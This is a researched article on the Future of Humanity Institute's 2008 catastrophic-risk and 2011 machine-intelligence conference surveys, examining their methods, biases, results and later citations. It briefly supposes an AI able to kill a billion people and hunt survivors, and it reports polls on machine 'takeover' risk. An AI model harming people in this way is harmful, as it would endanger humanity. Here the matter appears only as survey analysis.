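# The Future of Humanity Institute's conference surveys on catastrophic risk (2008) and machine intelligence (2011)

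## Why the institute surveyed its conference guests

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University gave guests at its conferences short questionnaires in July 2008 and January 2011. The 2008 survey asked guests to estimate how likely various wars, pandemics and new technologies were to kill a million people, a billion people or everyone before 2100. Their median answer (the middle one when all the answers are put in order) for the overall chance of human extinction was 19%, as Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) reported in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. The 2011 survey was about machines able to do virtually any mental work a human can. The median guest gave an even chance that such machines would exist by 2050, according to Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) in *Machine Intelligence Survey*. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote a brief technical report on each survey and advised readers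 to treat both sets of results with caution, especially the second.

### The institute and its guests

Bostrom, a philosopher, founded FHI in 2005 to study big-picture questions about human civilisation. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and James Martin provided its first funding through the Oxford school that bears his name. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, counts only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years. Sandberg was a researcher there himself, working on the ethics of human enhancement and, with Bostrom, on a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, the idea of running a copy of a brain on a computer. By his account, the institute came to focus in those years on emerging technologies, risks to humanity's future, and methods for thinking well about such uncertain matters. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising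 and hiring from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement.

FHI handed out the first questionnaire at its Global Catastrophic Risks conference, held at Oxford's Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008. A global catastrophic risk is any risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, with human extinction as the extreme case. The conference's opening evening was also the launch of a book of the same title that Bostrom had edited with Milan Ćirković.

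The speakers came from many fields. The conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) lists talks by John Oxford on the influenza pandemic of 1918, Peter Taylor on how insurers model catastrophes, and Christopher Wills on how quickly tropical forests recover their diversity. Joseph Cirincione described the day in 1995 when Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for an American attack. Of the twenty-one talks, four were about space (asteroids and comets, exploding stars, and the far future of the universe), two were about nuclear weapons, and one each was about artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and climate change.

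Sandberg and Bostrom's questionnaire listed eight specific kinds of disaster. None came from space, so an astronomer who filled it in was guessing outside their field on every one, and a specialist in nuclear terrorism was an expert on only one or two. The speakers' names are known, but Sandberg and Bostrom did not report which guests answered or how many.

The second questionnaire followed on 16 January 2011 at the Winter Intelligence conference. Sandberg describes the conference as FHI's first explicitly about AI and the start of the institute's turn towards the subject. Demis Hassabis of the newly founded AI company DeepMind spoke there, and the organisers circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines far cleverer than people. The guests came from a narrower range of fields than in 2008, but they were still a mixed group. Of the 35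 people who returned a form, eight worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The rest came from fields including neuroscience, literature and business.

Sandberg and Bostrom told guests on the form itself that the poll was meant to "informally elicit this conference's views". A questionnaire handed out at a conference can do that, but treating the guests' views as those of another group, such as AI researchers in general, is problematic.

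### Opinion where there is no record

Researchers have estimated the yearly probabilities of asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and solar storms without polls, using historical and geological records, though they disagree a good deal about how to interpret those records. Human extinction has no such record because it has never happened, and nobody would be left to record it if it had. Human-level AI had no past cases either when the surveys took place in 2008 and 2011. A probability for either event therefore expresses how strongly someone believes it will happen, given whatever indirect evidence they have, rather than how often it has happened before.

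Estimates of catastrophic risk often rely on subjective opinion. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources and found that 45% did so at least in part, including every source that discussed the threat from AI.

Expert elicitation means collecting judgements from knowledgeable people where data are lacking. FHI used one of the simplest forms. Each guest guessed without training or feedback, and Sandberg and Bostrom took the median, which a single extreme answer can hardly move. In 2011, one guest gave 3050 as the year by which there was an even chance of human-level AI. In an average of 35 answers, changing one answer from 2050 to 3050 moves the result almost thirty years later.

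Pooling guesses can also improve accuracy by cancelling out some of people's individual errors, but it does not remove an error they all share. Suppose each guess misses the truth by a shared error *b* plus a personal error of typical size *s*. If the personal errors are independent and as often too high as too low, the average of *n* guesses misses by roughly *b*, give or take *s*/√*n*. With 100 people, the personal part shrinks to a tenth of its size, while *b* is unchanged.

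Conference guests are likely to share mistakes. Beard and colleagues point out that it is difficult to keep answers independent when people complete a survey at a conference. The guests in 2008 had plenty of opportunity to influence one another. In *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), a blog post summing up the talks and workshops four days after the conference closed, Sandberg wrote that the top worries seemed to be bioweapons, nanoweapons, superintelligence and disasters nobody had thought of yet. He was one of the two men who ran the survey, but he already had a low opinion of the method, and warned in the same post that simply asking people for likelihoods will "invite cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability with concern".

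Better methods existed, such as the Delphi technique, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. A panel of experts answers the same questions over two or more rounds. After each round, a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, outliers have to defend their positions, and all the panellists may revise their answers. Someone who has overlooked a fact can learn it from a colleague's reasons before giving a final answer. Long before FHI existed, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) used a Delphi study to ask AI experts when various products would reach prototype and market. The technique takes time and organisation, and some panellists will move their answers towards the group's to avoid disagreement.

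Roger Cooke's "classical" method changes how the experts' answers are combined. The organiser includes test questions whose answers are known or easily found, and gives more weight to the experts who do well on them. A related idea is calibration. Of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely, about 70% turn out to be true. Several studies have found that weighting by test questions works better than a plain average. The method is harder to apply to extinction, as Beard and colleagues note, because no test can show who is good at forecasting unprecedented events. Skill at predicting next year's AI results may or may not carry over to predictions about the end of the century.

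They rate weighted polls no higher than plain ones for this purpose. They rate Delphi and related methods higher on rigour and the handling of uncertainty, but lower on how easily a small group can run them. By that assessment, FHI gave up some quality in 2008 and 2011 by not running a Delphi panel. That may have been an easy choice for a very small institute that already had a lecture hall full of guests.

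### Who ends up in the sample

The guests were a convenience sample, meaning that the researchers asked them because they were easy to reach, not because they represented a defined population. More rounds or better weights would not have changed that. Such a sample is prone to selection bias, the error that arises when its members differ from the people it is meant to represent. Non-response can add to the error, because people who never return the form or who leave a question blank may think differently from those who answer.

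An invented example shows how much differences in who attends and who responds can distort a survey result. In a field of 1,000 researchers, 200 (20%) expect human-level AI before 2050. A conference on the subject attracts 40 of those 200 and 40 of the other 800, so 50% of the guests expect it before 2050. The believers find the organisers' questionnaire interesting and 30 of them fill it in, but only 10 of the doubters do. Of the 40 completed forms, 75% say "before 2050", nearly four times the true figure, even though everyone answered honestly. A conference twice the size would produce the same 75% if people attended and responded in the same proportions.

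Nobody knows how FHI's guests as a whole would have answered, because nobody polled those who did not respond. In 2011 about 41% of the guests returned a form and some fifty did not. In a later survey, Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put one set of questions to four groups. Of the people from two Oxford conferences on general AI, 65% answered, against 10% of the members of the Greek association for AI. Müller and Bostrom attributed the differences partly to whether people knew who was asking. Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2011) in *When will we get our robot overlords?*, called the 2011 survey a small study of a self-selected group that "doesn't prove anything in particular".

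### Earlier polls of AI researchers

Polling on machine intelligence was by then almost forty years old. Donald Michie, who worked in the field at the University of Edinburgh, published the earliest known results in *Nature* in February 1973. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) wrote that an objective basis for predicting the field's progress would be desirable, but that there was none and one could only record samples of opinion, which is still the reason for polling on extinction. In 1972 he had polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence.

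Michie's respondents were a good deal more cautious than the reputation of early AI suggests. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, reports that 27% expected a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human within 20 years, 32% expected one in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. (Müller and Bostrom reprint the results as percentages, but their figures add up to only 62 and look like head counts.) Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median at 50 years, or 2022, which is a longer wait than almost any later survey has found. She adds that the poll seems to have had only five possible answers, so someone who thought 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

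Another question concerned the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. In June 1972, Michie and nine other men from the field and its industries had met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from machine intelligence, as *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* recounts. Michie reported that the group worried about city dwellers coming to depend on computer systems that no one could fully understand or control.

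How the 67 were chosen is unknown. AI Impacts, a research project that collects such polls, says in *Michie Survey* that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question before 2005.

A conference vote the next year was much more like FHI's surveys. In July 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a meeting to mark fifty years since the summer project there that gave the field its name. Participants voted on multiple-choice questions with wireless handsets. The organisers never published the results, but Vincent Müller, who had taken part, obtained them and published a selection with Bostrom. One question was about when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence".

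| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

Four in ten voters in the 2006 poll answered "never", but this may overstate the share of AI researchers who thought human-level AI impossible. Many of the voters were probably students, according to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, and some may have taken "every other aspect" to include consciousness. Two other votes from the same day fit the second explanation. "Never" received 21% when the question was when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought, and 14% when it was about understanding the brain's architecture well enough to do so. Turnout also changed, from 123 votes on the first question to 89 and 110 on the others, so part of the difference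 may come from who voted.

In both polls each person picked a single answer, so a researcher who saw a 30% chance of human-level AI within twenty years and a 60% chance within fifty could not report both estimates. Two more polls followed, one by Bruce Klein in 2007 and one at the AGI-09 conference in 2009. In 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom asked each guest for the years by which the chance of human-level AI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

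## The 2008 survey of catastrophic risks

### Eight kinds of disaster

For each of the eight disasters on the 2008 questionnaire, guests gave a separate estimate for each of the three death tolls, and they gave one more figure for extinction overall. Two of the eight disasters involve molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building things atom by atom that could make new kinds of weapon possible. Sandberg and Bostrom published these medians:

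| Disaster before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
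| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | – | – | 19% |

Participants estimated total deaths over the whole period for wars, AI and nuclear terrorism, so deaths from several smaller wars could add up to a million. For pandemics and nanotech accidents, they estimated deaths from only the single biggest event.

The five-page report omits the response rate and the questionnaire as well as the number of respondents. Readers therefore cannot check how the form defined "superintelligent AI", or whether the overall question came before or after the eight specific ones. An appendix plots the individual answers as grey dots, which Sandberg and Bostrom moved slightly apart so that identical answers would all be visible. Counting the dots for a question would at best show how many guests answered it. It would not give the response rate, because guests who left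 the question blank or never returned the form have no dot.

Sandberg and Bostrom left the blanks out of the medians, though they acknowledged that some might have meant zero. Counting those as zeros could lower a median considerably. Suppose 21 guests answered a question and ten left it blank. The median is the eleventh-lowest answer, but if all ten blanks meant zero, the true median is the sixth-lowest of the 21 answers. Because of the blanks, each of the 25 medians may also come from a slightly different set of people.

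### Adding up the extinction risks

The eight extinction medians add up to 17.6%. Simple addition slightly overstates the combined risk, because it counts futures with two fatal disasters twice. If the eight risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each one:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997 ≈ 0.836

That leaves a 16.4% chance of extinction, compared with the guests' overall median of 19%.

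The guests were invited to add risks that were not on the list. Several wrote down totalitarian world government, climate-induced disasters or shortages of resources. Others suggested asteroid impacts, physics experiments, and contamination brought back by space probes. Nobody put a probability on these, and subtracting medians does not produce one, so the missing 2.6 percentage points are not the guests' estimate for everything that was not on the list.

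The medians for individual risks need not add up to the median total, even when every guest's own answers add up. Suppose one guest gives two risks 0% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 0%, and a third gives each 1%. The median for each risk is 1%, so the medians add up to 2%, but the guests' totals are 10%, 10% and 2%, with a median of 10%. With other sets of answers, the medians can add up to more than the median total.

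The categories also overlap. The 4% for all wars should already include the 1% for nuclear wars, and the combined figure falls to 15.6% if nuclear wars aren't counted separately. Armies could also use engineered diseases or nanotech weapons. Yet the extinction median for nanotech weapons (5%) is higher than the one for all wars (4%), which could not happen if the same guests had answered both questions consistently and counted every nanotech attack as a war. Some may have been thinking of attacks by terrorists, or different people may have left each question blank.

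### What guests may have had in mind

The median estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction are both 5% for AI, but 5% and 0.05% for natural pandemics. Dividing the extinction median by the billion-death median roughly indicates how likely participants thought it was that a disaster on that scale would kill everyone. The result is 100% for AI, 50% for nanotech weapons, 20% for an engineered pandemic, 10% for nuclear wars and 1% for a natural pandemic. These figures are rough because the ratio of the medians may differ from the typical participant's ratio, and participants who favoured round numbers could easily have given 5% for both AI questions.

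Still, there is a plausible reason for the hundredfold difference between AI and natural disease. The guests seem to have imagined an AI that could kill a billion people as an opponent that could also find the survivors and would have no reason to stop. A natural disease does not look for survivors. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), to kill everyone it would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and evade detection, cures and other countermeasures. Evolution may also work against it, since there is often a trade-off between how deadly a disease is and how well it spreads. Engineers might be able to combine traits that evolution tends to keep apart, which would explain why the guests put engineered pandemics between natural ones and AI.

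The 5% for AI is also hard to interpret because the survey had no question about whether superintelligent AI would exist by 2100. Two guests who would want very different policies could therefore both have written 5%. One might have thought superintelligent AI was certain to arrive and had a 5% chance of killing everyone, while the other thought it had only a 10% chance of arriving but a 50% chance of killing everyone if it did.

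When asked what they would recommend to policymakers, the guests disagreed. Some proposed not funding emerging technologies such as AI and nanotechnology. Others wanted crash programmes to ensure that the technologies ended up in the right hands and could help against other catastrophes. The guests agreed more on defences against the misuse of biotechnology. They also discussed a global body, like the UN's climate panel, to study catastrophic risk and act on it.

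### The forecasts since 2008

Two of the eight disasters have already passed the lowest threshold. Johnson (2024), in *For the Good of the Globe*, cites a World Health Organization figure of about 15 million excess deaths associated with COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. By most estimates, the wars in Syria, Ethiopia and Ukraine have together killed more than a million people. The guests had expected wars to pass the threshold, giving this a median probability of 98%.

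The origin of the virus that causes COVID-19 is still disputed, so it is unclear which pandemic forecast came true. If the virus passed to people from animals, it caused the natural pandemic that participants thought 60% likely. If it escaped from a laboratory where scientists had modified it, it caused the engineered pandemic they thought 30% likely. A natural virus that escaped from a laboratory would not fit neatly into either category. One pandemic cannot show whether either estimate was good, since an event with a probability of 30% or 60% can easily happen.

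Since 2008 there have been no nuclear wars or acts of nuclear terrorism, and nobody has built molecular nanotech weapons, which the survey's respondents considered more likely than AI to kill a million people. The period their forecasts cover won't end for more than seventy years.

None of this tests the extinction estimates. Pandemics and wars that kill a million people have happened many times, so guests could use history to estimate their likelihood. Someone can do that well and still be wrong about extinction by a factor of a thousand. Humanity's survival so far is not much of a test either. If the risk of extinction by 2100 were 19% and spread evenly over time, there would have been about a 96% chance of reaching December 2026. If it were 1%, the chance would have been 99.8%. Survival until then would be likely either way, and even more likely if most of the danger came from later technology.

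COVID-19 has nevertheless come up in arguments about extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from natural pandemics by 2100 at 1 in 10,000. His estimate covers a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, objected that nobody would expect even one such catastrophe if COVID-19 happened 10,000 times. The objection would apply even more strongly to the FHI guests' median estimate, which was 1 in 2,000 for extinction alone. But as Steven Byrnes replied, the right thought experiment is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier than COVID-19.

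Ord argues that humans and similar species have lasted too long for the natural extinction risk to be above 0.1% per century. The participants' estimate of 0.05% for natural pandemics is within that limit. There is no such limit for AI, nanotechnology or engineered diseases, which account for most of the total.

### Objections to the survey

Sandberg and Bostrom said readers should take the results with "a grain of salt". They expected many cognitive biases to have affected the answers, and named two. One is unpacking bias, the tendency to judge an event more likely when someone spells out the different ways it could happen. For example, when people estimate the shares of deaths from cancer, heart disease and other natural causes separately, the total is typically higher than their estimate for natural causes as a whole. Going through eight disasters one by one may have raised the guests'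 estimates in the same way. The survey's estimates for the separate disasters add up to slightly less than its overall estimate, but this is weak evidence against unpacking bias, because medians need not add up and the order of the questions is unknown.

The other bias they named is the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It could have raised the estimates of guests at a four-day conference on catastrophes, who had plenty of examples in mind. It can also lower estimates of human extinction, because nobody can remember one. A chapter by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in the book launched on the opening evening, covered how such errors affect judgements of global risk, but knowing about a bias does not remove it.

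Selection bias is a more serious problem, since people who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably already think that catastrophes are likely. However, the guests had also studied the subject more than most people, and someone who has never thought about extinction may dismiss it without considering the evidence. Most of the guests were not AI specialists either, so professional interest in the field can hardly explain why their median estimate for AI was more than a quarter of the overall figure.

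The second reply is some evidence against the idea that people simply exaggerate the danger they work on. It is weaker evidence that 5% was a good estimate, since non-specialists may have picked up a figure from the talks or from other guests. As for the first reply, worry and knowledge are hard to separate in a group like this, because people who worry about a subject tend to study it, and studying it may also make people worry. A survey of specialists chosen without regard to their views on extinction would help, but such surveys are still scarce. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a 2026 forum post, lists only three expert studies on that risk. It judges two of them biased, and the third had 13 participants.

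Beard and colleagues assessed opinion surveys in general as a way to estimate existential risk. They rated surveys medium for rigour and for how easily small groups can run them, and low for usefulness and for how they handle uncertainty. They added that remote, anonymous responses would only partly solve the problem of shared opinions, because many research communities are so close-knit that members influence one another anyway.

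They also complain that researchers on existential risk frequently repeat claims based on poor versions of a method even when better estimates exist. They add that audiences seem to respond at least as well to overconfident results from a few "experts" as to a large, careful survey with clearly stated uncertainty. The 2008 figures were easy to repeat in this way because each was a single number with no range.

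### From a questionnaire to a cost estimate

The most consequential use of the survey was probably in biosecurity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who worked at FHI, wanted to know whether reducing the risk of extinction from disease would be good value for money. They calculated the cost of saving one year of life as

cost per life-year = *C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*)

*C* is the cost of the programme, which they put at $250 billion for a century of better health systems worldwide. *N* is the expected number of extinction events in a century without the programme. *L* is the number of life-years lost in each event, about 10^16 if Earth would otherwise have had a population of ten billion for over a million years. *R* is the share of the risk that the programme removes, which they assumed to be 1%.

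Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three models for *N*, the first of which was the 2008 survey. With the respondents' median of 2% for engineered pandemics, the programme saves an expected 0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01, or two trillion, life-years, at 12.5 cents each. With their median of 0.05% for natural pandemics, each life-year costs $5. Millett and Snyder-Beattie present these costs as a range, but the two ends come from medians for different risks, so the range does not show how uncertain the respondents were about either risk.

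"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" calls the survey's estimates "likely highly subjective and unreliable" and notes that the survey did not correct for response bias or calibrate its respondents. It therefore adds two other models. One starts from a risk assessment of laboratory research on dangerous viruses and assumes that one in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would lead to extinction, a figure the paper admits is "somewhat arbitrary". The other extrapolates from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks to attacks that would kill more than five billion people.

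| Source of *N* | Extinction events per century | Cost per life-year | Cost with future benefits discounted at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Virus research | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Wars and terrorism | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

The guests' 2% is more than a hundred times higher than any estimate from the other models. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's main conclusion, that preventing extinction is a better use of biosecurity money than preventing small attacks, holds in all three models. But the difference matters a lot to a government that mainly cares about people alive now and in the near future. Such a government would discount later benefits, and only with the survey's figures would the cost then be under $100,000 per healthy year of life, which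 rich countries typically consider reasonable.

Thorstad criticised the calculation directly. In *Exaggerating the risks* he wrote that Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer little credible support for their risk estimates. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, made a different objection, which applies even if the 2% is right. People who escape extinction by disease may still die out from something else, so the programme does not secure a million years of human life. If *r* is the total risk of extinction per century and *b* is the part due to disease, then removing 1% of *b* in every century adds

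10^12 × 0.01*b* / [*r*(*r* − 0.01*b*)]

life-years in expectation, where 10^12 is the number of years that ten billion people live in a century. With *b* at 2% and *r* at 20%, the result is about five billion life-years instead of two trillion, and the cost of each rises from 12.5 cents to $50. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, which Thorstad considers more realistic, the cost is $250. By comparison, he estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

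Thorstad's table gives the low end of the survey's range as 0.005, but the original figure is 0.0005. The correct figure raises the two costs he reports tenfold, to about $2,000 and $10,000, so the error made his case look weaker than it is.

One of Thorstad's sources for a total risk of around 20% is the 2008 survey, where the median estimate was 19%. Anyone who trusts the guests enough to use their 2% should presumably trust their 19% too, and the higher the total risk, the less a biosecurity programme can achieve. But the guests' estimate only covers the period up to 2100, and Thorstad applies the 20% to every later century as well. At that level of risk, humanity would last about five more centuries on average, compared with 10,000 if the risk fell to 0.01% per century. Someone who gives such a fall a 10% chance should expect about 1,000 centuries, which restores much of the programme's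 value. Thorstad acknowledges that a permanent fall in risk could rescue the argument, and deals with it mainly in other work.

Bostrom also cited the 19% estimate in a 2013 paper on preventing existential risk, where he called the survey an informal poll and warned that the respondents might not represent experts more widely. Thorstad cites it without that warning, as an example of what "many longtermists" believe. Longtermists hold that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority, but the survey report does not show how many respondents held that view.

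The figures become harder to trace as later papers cite earlier ones. Johnson writes that experts have estimated a chance of up to 1 in 1,000 that an artificial pandemic will cause human extinction within a century, and cites Millett and Snyder-Beattie along with another author. None of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three models gives that number. One uses the survey's estimate of 1 in 50 for engineered pandemics, and the highest estimate from the other two is about 1 in 7,000.

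## The 2011 survey of machine intelligence

Sandberg and Bostrom documented their second survey much better than their first. In the 2011 report, they reprinted the form, stated how many people returned it, and gave quartiles and extremes as well as medians for the main question.

Thirty-five guests anonymously completed a paper form with eight questions. On it, Sandberg and Bostrom defined a human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as one that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including tasks that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The definition does not require physical work or limit cost, so a machine could qualify even if it cost a million pounds an hour to do a lawyer's work.

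The guests included students as well as experts, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's conference notice, *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011*. Most respondents had thought seriously about the subject before they came. According to AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, they were split roughly evenly between having a "significant interest" in it, a minor research focus on it and a major one.

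### When HLMI would arrive

Guests gave their years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress", and could also answer "never".

| Chance of HLMI | Earliest answer | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest year given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

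The guests agreed fairly well on the 10% date for HLMI but hardly at all on the 90% date. The middle half of the answers spans 10 years for the 10% date, 40 for the 50% date and 150 for the 90% date. Most people rounded to a decade, so the table's figure of 2050 for the 50% date is approximate. It also assumes, as the question did, that no catastrophe halts progress. Someone who accepted that figure but saw a 10% chance of such a catastrophe before 2050 would put the overall chance of HLMI by then at about 45%.

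The table also leaves out some of the doubters. Two of the 35 respondents thought HLMI impossible, and three gave answers implying that its eventual chance was between 50% and 90%, so none of the five had a year to give for 90%. Sandberg and Bostrom report the dates of the "remaining responses", which seems to mean the other 30. They could instead have ranked the five answers last, since "never" is later than any year. The median would then be the eighteenth of 35 answers instead of the midpoint between the fifteenth and sixteenth of 30, which would move the 90% date from 2150 to somewhere between 2150 and 2250. The 50% date would probably move less, since only two people had no year for it.

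AI Impacts gives 2015 as the first quartile of the dates by which respondents saw a 10% chance of HLMI. In the original report, 2015 is the earliest answer and the first quartile is 2020. The error makes it look as if a quarter of respondents put that date within about four years of the survey.

### Who would build it, and what would follow

Guests thought industry, academia and the military or government were the most likely to build HLMI first, with no significant difference between the three. They thought small groups and open-source projects were less likely to do so. Suggestions under "other" included the finance industry and an accident in a project meant to produce a narrower kind of AI.

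Respondents were also divided on how closely the first HLMI would resemble a human brain. Of the 32 who answered, eight expected a very close copy such as a whole brain emulation, twelve expected something substantially inspired by biology, and twelve expected something completely artificial. Random choices among the three options would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time. Still, eight votes for emulation is a lot, and the venue may have influenced the result, since Sandberg and Bostrom had written a roadmap for emulation. Müller and Bostrom later asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. Whole brain emulation was selected by 46% of the people from the two Oxford conferences on general AI and by none of the highly cited AI researchers.

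Guests divided their probability among five possible outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". The two extremes received the most weight. Sandberg and Bostrom found that many guests had put a lot of weight on both extremes, so the pattern was not simply a split between optimists and pessimists. One guest remarked that both could come true together, with great benefits and an extraordinary need for control.

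The report shows the average probabilities only in a chart. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in the thread *Sandberg, A. and Bostrom, N. (2011): Machine Intelligence Survey*, gave the figure for "extremely bad" as 33% and compared it with the 5% for extinction by AI in the 2008 survey. The commenter thought both figures might need adjusting, saying that FHI used the end of the world for fund-raising and had polled its "friends and associates".

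The two numbers come from different questions. The 2008 guests had to allow for the chance that superintelligent AI would not arrive by 2100, while the 2011 guests were told to assume that HLMI existed and were given no deadline. "Extremely bad" can also cover more than extinction, and the 33% is presumably an average, which a few high answers can raise. Even so, the gap is large. If every extremely bad outcome meant extinction before 2100, someone who held both views would have to think that HLMI had only a 15% chance of arriving this century, and most of the 2011 guests thought it far more likely. The guests at the 2011 AI conference were probably more worried about AI than the mixed crowd of 2008.

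Sandberg and Bostrom also looked for correlations between the answers and found three that were statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. For example, people who gave later dates for a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence tended to expect neutral consequences, with a correlation of 0.8. In so small a sample, one or two unusual respondents can produce a correlation like that.

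### Professions that seemed to agree

The survey found no significant differences between philosophers, AI and robotics people, other computer scientists and everyone else, and Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that views "did not link strongly" to formal background. With only six philosophers and eight people in AI and robotics, the test had little chance of finding a link. For two groups of eight, the averages must differ by slightly more than one standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance between one person's answer and the group's average) to be significantly different on a standard test. On one question, the philosophers' median was 50% and the general academics' was 70%, but the difference was not significant.

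The report's list of comparisons also omits the dates, which are the most quoted answers. Judging by the quartiles, the 50% dates had a standard deviation of at least thirty years, so the test would probably have missed a difference even if AI researchers had expected HLMI twenty years earlier than philosophers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* nevertheless cites the survey as a sign that computer scientists and other academics hold similar views, with the caveat that AI Impacts had not investigated the evidence further.

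### Two earlier polls with similar dates

Sandberg and Bostrom compared their results with a poll from AGI-09, a March 2009 conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's. In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) reported the answers of 21 participants, 17 of them active AI researchers. The participants estimated when AI would reach several milestones, including passing third-grade exams (for children of about nine), passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a human, and doing science worthy of a Nobel prize.

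| Poll and milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, third grade | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| AGI-09, Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AGI-09, Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| FHI 2011, HLMI | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |

Summaries of such polls usually quote the Turing-test dates, which make the AGI-09 group look ten years more optimistic than FHI's guests. But it is unclear how the participants understood the test. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, some of them asked, and the organisers suggested a one-hour conversation instead of a five-minute one that a chatbot might win with tricks. Nobel-quality science is closer to FHI's definition, which includes scientific creativity, and for that milestone the gap is only five years. With 21 answers in one survey and about 30 in the other, a five-year gap is too small to interpret.

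Opinions on the dangers varied as much in Washington as in Oxford. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) asked 21 respondents what would happen if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the first AI to pass the Turing test. Four saw more than a 60% chance of a bad outcome for humanity, whichever of them built it.

The second comparison was with a 2007 online poll by the futurist Bruce Klein. Klein asked a single question, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?", and received 888 responses. About half gave a date before 2050. According to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*, the responses came from "friends" of an unspecified kind, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought AI optimists dominated the poll.

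All three polls point to the middle of the century, and Sandberg and Bostrom called their results compatible with the others. The three groups were not independent, however, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Müller and Bostrom mention "significant overlap" between the people at AGI-09 and those FHI polled in 2011, so some of the agreement may come from the same people answering twice. Sandberg, blogging as Anders3, observed that people who answer such surveys "seem to have a fairly similar mental model".

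Grace (2015), in *A summary of AI surveys*, takes a similar view of the agreement across a larger set of polls. She thinks it is "probably mostly evidence that people talk to each other" and hear the same famous predictions. She adds that it is still some evidence of accuracy, because wildly different results would have proved most of the surveys wrong. That is a weak test, and the agreement weakens when other polls are considered. A 2005 poll of 26 contributors to reports on new technologies, few of whom worked in AI, had a median of 2085, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). Goertzel and colleagues counted the AI@50 vote as agreeing with their own results, although about four in five voters said "more than 50 years" or "never".

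### Do optimists choose the field?

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that if people in this community share an error, it makes their dates too early. A person's forecast depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as an optimistic temperament. Among people who know the same amount about AI, the optimistic ones are more likely to think it is worth a career, and the most optimistic are more likely to work on AGI. The experts would then expect AI sooner than other people with the same knowledge would.

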